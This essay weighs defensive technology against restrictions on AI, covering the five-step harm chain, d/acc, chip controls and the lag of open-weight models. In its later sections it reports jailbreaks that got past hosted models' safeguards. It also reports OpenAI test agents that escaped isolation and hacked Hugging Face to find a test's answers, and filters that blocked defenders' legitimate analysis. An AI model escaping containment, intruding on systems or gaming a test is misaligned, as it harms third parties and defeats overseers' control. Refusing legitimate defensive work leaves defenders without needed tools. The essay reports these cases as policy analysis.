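# When defensive technology rather than rules must carry the burden of AI risk

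## What does it mean to defend against AI harms instead of restricting AI?

AI can do harm because someone misuses it or because it behaves in a way nobody intended. The two broad ways to reduce that harm are restriction and defence. A restriction limits which AI capabilities developers build, who may use them, or what the AI will do. Licences for training large models are restrictions, and so is a chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A defence works outside the AI system and makes a harmful use harder, less likely to succeed, or less damaging. A spam filter is a defence against fraud, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A hospital's backup generator is a defence against attacks on the power grid.

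Efforts to manage frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have focused heavily on restricting them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out this imbalance and compares it with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The paper cites an OECD estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to such preparation.

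### The path from a model to a harm

The most useful tool in that paper is a five-step causal chain. Someone builds an AI capability (development), and it becomes available to users (diffusion). A user operates it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or not (use). This leads to a first damaging event (initial harm), which causes further losses (impact).

The paper's running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular recipients. A company develops and releases a general-purpose model that writes fluently. A cybercriminal uses the model to mass-produce convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

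Restrictions act on the development and diffusion of AI. In the phishing case, the developer might train the model to refuse requests that look like fraud, or make its output easier to recognise as machine-written. The developer might also release the model in stages, or offer it only through its own servers and close the accounts of customers who break its terms of service.

A developer's safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring it adds to prevent misuse. Developers stack them because each one fails some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and a content monitor. It calls this "defence-in-depth", which can be confusing because every layer in the example restricts the AI. Even so, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to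 the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reported that attackers could still consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, though developers had greatly increased the effort required.

Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, which it can't do with an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, can run the model privately, switch off any external filter and train away the remaining safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies once they spread. The Singapore AI Safety Institute estimates that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, a lag that gives defenders a little time to prepare (an adaptation buffer). It also credits open-weight models with distributing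 power, reducing single points of failure and making safety research easier.

Even a developer with full control over an AI system faces the problem of dual use, where the same capability serves good and bad ends. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a system that finds flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. The harm lies in how the fraudster combines the email with the rest of the scam, and the model has no information about that. They concluded that safeguards against misuse are inherently brittle and that the main defences must be elsewhere.

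The argument is strong for email but weaker when the request itself suggests harmful intent. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a pathogen more contagious, for example. Some do, though, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology would also hinder students and disease researchers.

They use "adaptation" to mean measures that act on the rest of the chain, reducing harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

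Avoidance measures act before AI is used to cause harm. They make the harmful act more difficult, or less attractive than the alternatives. The arms manufacturer could make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state could make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal.

Defence comes between the use and the initial harm. The emails go out, but software flags suspicious messages and the staff have had training. Only a handful of people can open the most sensitive files, and they need approval from colleagues to do so.

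Remedy comes after the break-in. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can discourage engineers from working for the foreign buyer, since stolen plans are often of limited use without know-how that isn't written down. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account for general readers, Bernardi uses a financial scam as the example instead, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

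Bernardi and colleagues use "defence" narrowly, for measures at one point in the chain. The word can also be used more widely for any protective measure outside the AI system, which includes avoidance and remedy.

Avoidance is most promising where there is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, material or service that attackers need and few parties control. For example, someone who has designed a virus on a computer still has to obtain the genetic material, and the easy way is to order it from a company. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on AI that needs little computing power, suggests that officials identify the raw materials and datasets that particular attacks require and strongly protect them. Phishing has no similar chokepoint because names and email addresses are widely available, so defense against it depends mostly on the later steps.

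Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to three larger threats. They offer the entries as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any would work.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in an election | Criminal penalties for interference; proof that account holders are human | Public awareness campaigns; records of where media came from; detection tools | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |
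| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | International agreements on prosecuting attackers; better detection of intrusions | AI tools that find and patch flaws; networks for sharing warnings | Compensation; backup systems; rapid repair plans |
| Institutions ceding decisions to AI | Limits on automation in high-stakes fields | Human oversight of certain decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removal of harmful AI decision-makers; shared incident reports |

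### Who has to obey

The chain sorts measures by where they act, not by who has to obey them. In the table, a legal limit on automation counts as avoidance, even though it is a rule about what AI may do and does not constrain an organisation that ignores it. People who argue for "defence" over "regulation" often fail to distinguish between rules that restrict AI, rules that require someone to deploy a defence, and defences that people adopt without any rule.

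Rules that restrict AI apply to its developers, sellers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor list export controls on hardware and software, licences for building or distributing powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. They group these under nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Such rules work on compliant actors, those who are willing to follow them or whom a government can force to. A developer may also restrict its own model without a legal requirement, and most safeguards began that way.

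A defence mandate is a law that obliges someone to install or operate a defence. The defender or a supplier has to comply, so the law depends much less on the attacker's willingness to obey it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a provision of this type from the US AI Action Plan of 2025, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that robustly screen their orders. A provider that screens may also refuse an order from a terrorist who has never heard of the policy. But mandates have gaps. This one, as the paper describes it, applies only to researchers with federal funding, so other buyers can still look for a company that does not screen.

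Many defences work without anyone having to obey a rule, as long as someone finds them worth paying for. Email providers scan for fraud and browser makers block malicious sites as part of their products. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google added language models to the tools it uses to look for flaws in open-source software.

Protection tends to combine technology with rules and changes in attitude. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. It attributes the fall to crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, together with awareness campaigns, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Speed limits restrain only drivers who respect them or fear the police, whereas crumple zones also protect people hit by reckless drivers.

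### Differential development, d/acc and resilience

The idea predates the current generation of AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. The world has many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, so a ban is hard to enforce completely, especially if the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. In his view, an imperfect ban is enough for some hazards, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For others, such as microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could kill everyone.

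On this view, people can influence the pace and order of invention. Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear should come early, and biological weapons as late as possible. Holding back dangerous technologies is still restriction, and in the same paper Bostrom even accepts the use of force against a country that presses ahead with a hazardous technology without sufficient regulation.

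Two decades later Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, made a political argument for the idea in *My techno-optimism* and gave it a catchier name, d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The essay offers d/acc as an alternative to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress in nearly every area. Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The essay credits earlier work on differential technology development, including a 2022 exposition by Oxford researchers.

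Buterin also argued that easy defence helps free government survive. Switzerland can devolve power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, a more secure internet reduces the need to pursue every hacker by intrusive means, and faster vaccines reduce the need for compulsion in a pandemic. Buterin divided the field into physical, biological, cyber and information defence, and distinguished cyber from information defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. The emphasis on decentralisation is hard to reconcile with defences that rely on chokepoints, such as a DNA supplier screening every order, because Buterin sees chokepoints as places where operators can gather information and shut people out.

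Within days, Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed the vision and raised two difficulties. The first is that most technologies are in some sense dual use, which makes the label "defensive" hard to apply. Many nuclear powers, for example, have described their weapons as defensive. Buterin had already granted that the boundary is blurry but denied that this defeats the principle. That seems right for spam filters and vaccines, but it is less reassuring for AI that finds software flaws. Nielsen's deeper worry is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. If they exist, Nielsen thought, the only sensible policy is not to find them, and d/acc includes no plan for avoiding their discovery.

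The 2024 adaptation paper made the philosophy more procedural. Besides the causal chain, it describes a cycle in which a society assesses risks, looks for responses, carries them out, measures the effect, and starts again. The paper uses "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this. Bernardi and colleagues worried most that readers would take the paper as a call to play down restrictions, which they still consider crucial.

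In January 2025 Buterin responded to the most compelling criticism of his approach, which came from the AI safety community. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, critics argued, good defences are not enough and someone must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary pause on AI hardware. He treated both as stopgaps because AI that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The time gained is therefore useful only if people spend it building defences.

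Narayanan and Kapoor went further the same year and asked policymakers to prioritise resilience and reject nonproliferation. They argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that falling costs would force ever harsher enforcement. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. Their case depends on AI remaining what they call a normal technology. They concede that some measures they favour, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

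*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) starts from that possibility and is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work well enough in every relevant domain. That standard is fair if a single failure could be catastrophic, but it is too strict for fraud or ordinary cybercrime, where societies absorb some losses every day.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposed ways to measure how resilient a society is. It also noted a tension in the concept of resilience, because coping with a shock means preserving the existing system, while adapting to one may mean changing it.

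Work from 2026 mostly pairs defence with restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, argues that societies should prepare while threats are still comparatively limited, but that preparation must not replace governance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* recommends resilience for risks that other mechanisms miss or are not yet mature enough to handle, and points to a societal resilience programme at the UK AI Security Institute. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies this reasoning to incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. It adds that societies must also be able to withstand their own emergency measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure to contain the system.

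## Whom do AI rules bind, and who escapes them?

The usual case for relying on defence begins with who obeys the law. Careful companies follow a rule on AI, while the people most likely to do harm ignore it. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some people who want to do harm with AI will not comply with rules about it.
2. They can get the capability they need anyway.
3. Governments cannot stop them with rules at a cost that society would tolerate.
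4. The rules do bind defenders, and deprive them of useful tools.
5. Defence must therefore carry the burden.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, accepts nearly all of this position. He calls restriction a losing battle and wants American companies to spread their strongest models widely so defenders can use them. Others accept some of the premises but draw a milder conclusion.

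### What a rule does to people who won't obey it

Some attackers will ignore the law. Ransomware gangs already break laws against extortion, and someone planning mass murder will not worry about a licence. But these violations don't show that laws have no effect, any more than burglaries and bombings show that laws on burglary and explosives have none. A rule should be judged by comparing the harm that occurs with it to the harm that would occur without it.

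A rule can reduce harm even if the attacker ignores it, as long as it binds someone the attacker depends on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build much of their policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* on this idea. They want sellers of advanced AI chips to apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. A smuggler will not fill in the forms honestly, but inspectors can expose the smuggling by comparing the declared inventory with the chips in the building.

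They also want AI companies to check who their customers are. A determined attacker may get through with a false identity, but this takes more work and leaves more evidence behind. The company can close the account of anyone it catches trying to get around the safeguards, but without identity checks that person can open another.

Attackers differ in skill, too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, despite limited expertise, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear what a similar group could do with an AI that gives expert advice. By the same logic, a hurdle that would barely slow a foreign intelligence service might stop such a group, or delay it until the police notice.

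Rules that deter only some attackers still help when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 people would each attempt an attack, independently, with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a rule deters 90 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because rules tend to deter the least capable people, who were the least likely to succeed. A 10% chance of catastrophe is still intolerable, so something else has to protect against the ten who remain.

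How far a rule reaches therefore varies with the actor.

| Actor | How a rule can reach them | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Directly, through orders, inspections and liability | Conduct that the government doesn't find out about |
| Customer of a hosted model | Through the developer's identity checks, filters and monitoring | False identities and new ways round the filters |
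| Small criminal or terrorist group | Through suppliers of chips, materials or hosted AI | Whatever the group can do with a downloaded model and ordinary equipment |
| Major hostile state | Through export controls, treaties and deterrence | Models that the state trains or steals |

### Can attackers get the capability anyway?

Attackers can often escape AI rules, though perhaps not immediately. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and Saxe notes that attackers can train these models further for hacking. He thinks serious attackers are unlikely to rely on a hosted model, where a dedicated team watches for abuse. If so, tighter filters on hosted models mostly affect people who are not the main danger.

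This claim applies to capabilities slightly behind the frontier. At any given time, some abilities exist only on the servers of a few companies, so a rule can cover every user until a rival catches up or someone steals the weights. That delay gives defenders an adaptation buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, but in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they write that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

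States are the hardest to bind with rules. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that AI companies can't realistically protect their weights against the most capable governments. Closing every route for espionage could take years. They write that a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that expelling them would send their talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore aim nonproliferation at terrorists and small rogue states, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain major powers.

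Companies also choose whether to publish weights, and governments could limit that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist, which would need China's agreement. Saxe doubts that the United States and China could cooperate enough, given their record on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful, because the United States has worked with both the Soviet Union and China, out of self-preservation, to keep weapons materials away from third parties. Both Saxe and Hendrycks and colleagues are arguing by analogy. The ban has to come before a model is released. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

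### The dispute over nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They leave room for debate about technologies that favour attackers but do only local damage. They would limit AI that can engineer pathogens or attack infrastructure, because cures take longer to develop than a new virus takes to spread, and utilities often run software that has gone unpatched for years.

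They would control AI mainly through chips. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests, and conclude that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Besides licences, they suggest software on the chips. With it, a chip could use signal delays to estimate which country it is in, and shut down if it isn't allowed there. They expect this to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, though not to provide perfect security.

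Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium, and that a single advance that made training much cheaper could make the whole scheme fail. The damage would be worse if defenders had relied on scarcity in the meantime. They also object that restrictions burden companies whose products someone else might misuse, and everyone who uses those products for ordinary purposes.

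Kapoor and Narayanan also describe how enforcement would become harsher. A government would have to control open-weight releases and then access to hosted models, and it might end up approving each new model. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to specify where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues set some limits. For example, they think AI changes too quickly for traditional licensing of safeguards, and suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their model to cause serious harm. Still, their programme includes mandatory government testing and the ban on publishing certain weights, so the worry about growing state control is reasonable.

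People disagree about bottlenecks partly because they disagree about which activity to control. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, so chip sales are a chokepoint, but running a published model takes far fewer chips. A terrorist who cannot buy a data centre can still download a model that someone else trained, so chip controls protect against terrorists only if those who have the chips do not publish dangerous models.

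Saxe makes the more practical objection that restricting frontier models would waste the advantages defenders have over attackers. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Yet he also wants hosted models to have monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse, which restrict users and depend on the developer's cooperation. He mainly objects to withholding capable models, and his position is compatible with a good deal of control over how people use them.

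He also argued that attackers had so far used AI mostly to improve familiar tactics, and that the crisis that restrictionists predicted had not arrived. His article appeared on 1 July 2026, at the end of an unusually direct test of restriction. Two weeks later, news emerged of an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish.

### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because, as it explained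 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government gave several reasons for the restriction. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave the more immediate reason that another company claimed to have jailbroken the model, bypassing its safeguards, and Anthropic would not pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks, so on this account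 the restriction was meant to give the government time to prepare its defences.

The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks, Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials went further, claiming in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear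 how the White House had learned of this.

One official said they left other companies' models alone because none exceeded Mythos's capabilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control agency, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and that the law did not require them to do so (S&P Global, 2026).

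Anthropic disputed much of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen only a narrow workaround, which revealed a few minor, known flaws. It suspected that no developer could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The company did support giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

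Two weeks of testing supported Anthropic on one narrow point, that Amazon's findings gave an attacker little that was new. Amazon's report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same one. The tests don't settle whether a better workaround could have reached the stronger abilities behind Fable's filters. Officials said one already had, but they gave no details that an outsider could check.

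The government relented in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. These terms all concern Anthropic's behaviour, and none mentions the hardening of government systems that was supposed to justify the lockdown.

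The directive bound Anthropic within hours, but its effect on attackers is much less clear. Foreign intelligence services lost any access they had to these two models but could still use any other model they could obtain. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws also lost access, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. An 18-day interruption might be justified if a hostile service was inside the system, but the public evidence is too limited to judge.

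The shutdown suggests that a hosted model does have a chokepoint, because Anthropic's control of its own service proved a very effective one. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that hosted models have none, and that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. But Anthropic could not tell permitted users from forbidden ones, because people open accounts with an email address, can disguise their location, and can pass answers on to someone else. It could therefore comply only by shutting out both groups.

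The American directive's legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user receives only answers and never sees the weights or the code. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, treating those answers as a release of the model stretches the rules considerably. Abroad, the shutdown strengthened calls for European countries to control their own AI. If those countries succeed, the next American directive will affect fewer people.

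### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company's AI tools had helped detect the intrusion. Its staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack log with leading models hosted by commercial developers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually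 take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

This is good evidence that restrictions can deprive defenders of tools they need. If a law had kept models like GLM-5.2 off the internet, Hugging Face would have lost its fallback during an emergency. But the company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack.

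Developers can also relax the filters for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI runs such a programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues favour the same approach for researchers who study pathogens. Such vetting removes much of the conflict between restriction and defence, but only for organisations that apply in time, and a small hospital is unlikely to have applied before it discovers a break-in.

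When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it did not know who was responsible. It observed that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while safeguards had delayed the company's own investigation. This looked like a clear case of rules that restrain only the law-abiding.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of several models in a supposedly isolated environment, with their tendency to refuse reduced and the usual filters switched off. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

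So the attack came from a company well within the reach of the law. The agents violated the limits on them, but OpenAI decided which models to test, how to isolate them and how closely to watch them. A rule on any of those decisions could have bound OpenAI. The argument from noncompliance assumes an attacker who intends harm and evades the authorities, so it does not cover harm that a compliant actor causes by mistake.

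California sued OpenAI in November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. The state seeks court orders to change the company's conduct, the surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

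California's allegations against OpenAI are unproven, but they suggest that rules have limits even when the state can identify and sue a company. California says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If that is right, a rule on testing would need to be paired with a duty to report incidents. The lawsuit also came too late to help Hugging Face, whose own staff and software had to stop the attack four months earlier.

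### The version that survives

Defensive technology must carry most of the burden when attackers can do the harm with capabilities that are already public or soon will be, when they don't need a supplier who could refuse them, and when the people undeterred by rules are numerous or dangerous enough to do unacceptable damage. Phishing fits well, because fraudsters don't depend on any one supplier who could stop them, and enough of them will ignore any law to keep phishing common.

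Rules can still reduce other harms, even if criminals ignore them. Rules on companies that sell genetic material can hinder someone trying to build a pathogen with advice from a downloaded model. Most attackers may lack the newest AI hacking abilities for a few months, and restrictions can preserve that delay, which helps if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Accidents during a developer's own tests call for rules on the developer, regardless of what criminals do.

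The complaint that rules take tools from defenders is also valid, as a reason to design the rules differently. Both the June shutdown and the July lockout happened because nobody had a quick way to tell defenders from attackers. Vetted access that organisations arrange in advance would help, and so would keeping capable models that defenders can run themselves, though attackers can run those models too.

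Even where all the premises hold, they show only that rules are insufficient, not that defence will work. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept that terrorists will eventually obtain dangerous models and still expect vaccines to come too late.

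## What decides whether defence can keep up with attack?

To keep up with attack, a defence must arrive in time, reach the people and systems under threat, stay affordable as attacks multiply, and fail no more often than society can bear. Researchers can roughly estimate how well a defence meets most of these requirements, and the results vary widely from one harm to another.

### The adaptation buffer

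A dangerous AI ability usually appears first in the models of one or two companies and spreads from there. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and when that ability is widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare, with or without AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into security software, screening orders of synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

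The buffer closes because matching what an earlier model could do gets much cheaper over time, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is the most capable system at the time, which a government might watch to learn how fast AI is advancing. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid. Chip export controls suit frontier targets, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which after a few years may be enough for an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster.

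Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem. A group that wants to spread a known virus needs only a model that is good enough, and gains little from waiting for the best. On this point Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI chips to enriched uranium. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

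An ability may move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip even faster than the couple of years she says it often takes. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

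Toner supports some restrictions. Delaying the spread of an ability lengthens the buffer, so she welcomes the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while. Earlier warning also lengthens it, so she values trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner thought this was enough warning and that the buffer for that ability had begun. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

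Some people reply that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the best model can always beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. A better model may design a vaccine faster, but somebody still has to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients.

### How long the lag lasts

The easiest part of the buffer to measure is the lag between a closed model and an open-weight model that matches it. Recent estimates range from three to seven months, and much of the spread comes from how researchers measured the lag.

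In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the test scores many times, recalculated both models' ratings each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. That is a lenient standard, and when they required the open model's rating to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They also warned that their method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and companies don't always release their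 best models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the release dates of models with similar results. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginners' exercises to problems for people with a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February, a lag of four months.

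AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders who fight back. Based on both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

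By October a newer model, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight field. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. Epoch's first such index drew on about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

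Much of the apparent widening of the lag since July comes from a difference in method. Epoch counted back from October, whereas AISI counted from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it trailed GPT-5.4 by about five months, well inside AISI's range. Defenders can use the gap between releases to see how long a lead lasted before an open-weight model caught up. Counting back from today measures how long ago the best abilities that anyone can now download first appeared, a figure that rises every day until a stronger open-weight model is released.

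The latest results fit the same range or fall a little below it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier in December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that Kimi performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and it is one of the two models that the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using that month. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so five months after Mythos 5's release anyone in the world could download a model with comparable results on these tests.

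The lag in one field is a poor guide to the lag in another. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so the same lag may not hold for biology. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about flat-pack furniture. All of these figures apply only to attackers who have to wait for open weights, not to those who can get past a hosted model's safeguards or steal its weights.

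### From a lag to a usable margin

A buffer is long enough only if defenders can finish the job before it closes. The usable margin is

margin = buffer − deployment time.

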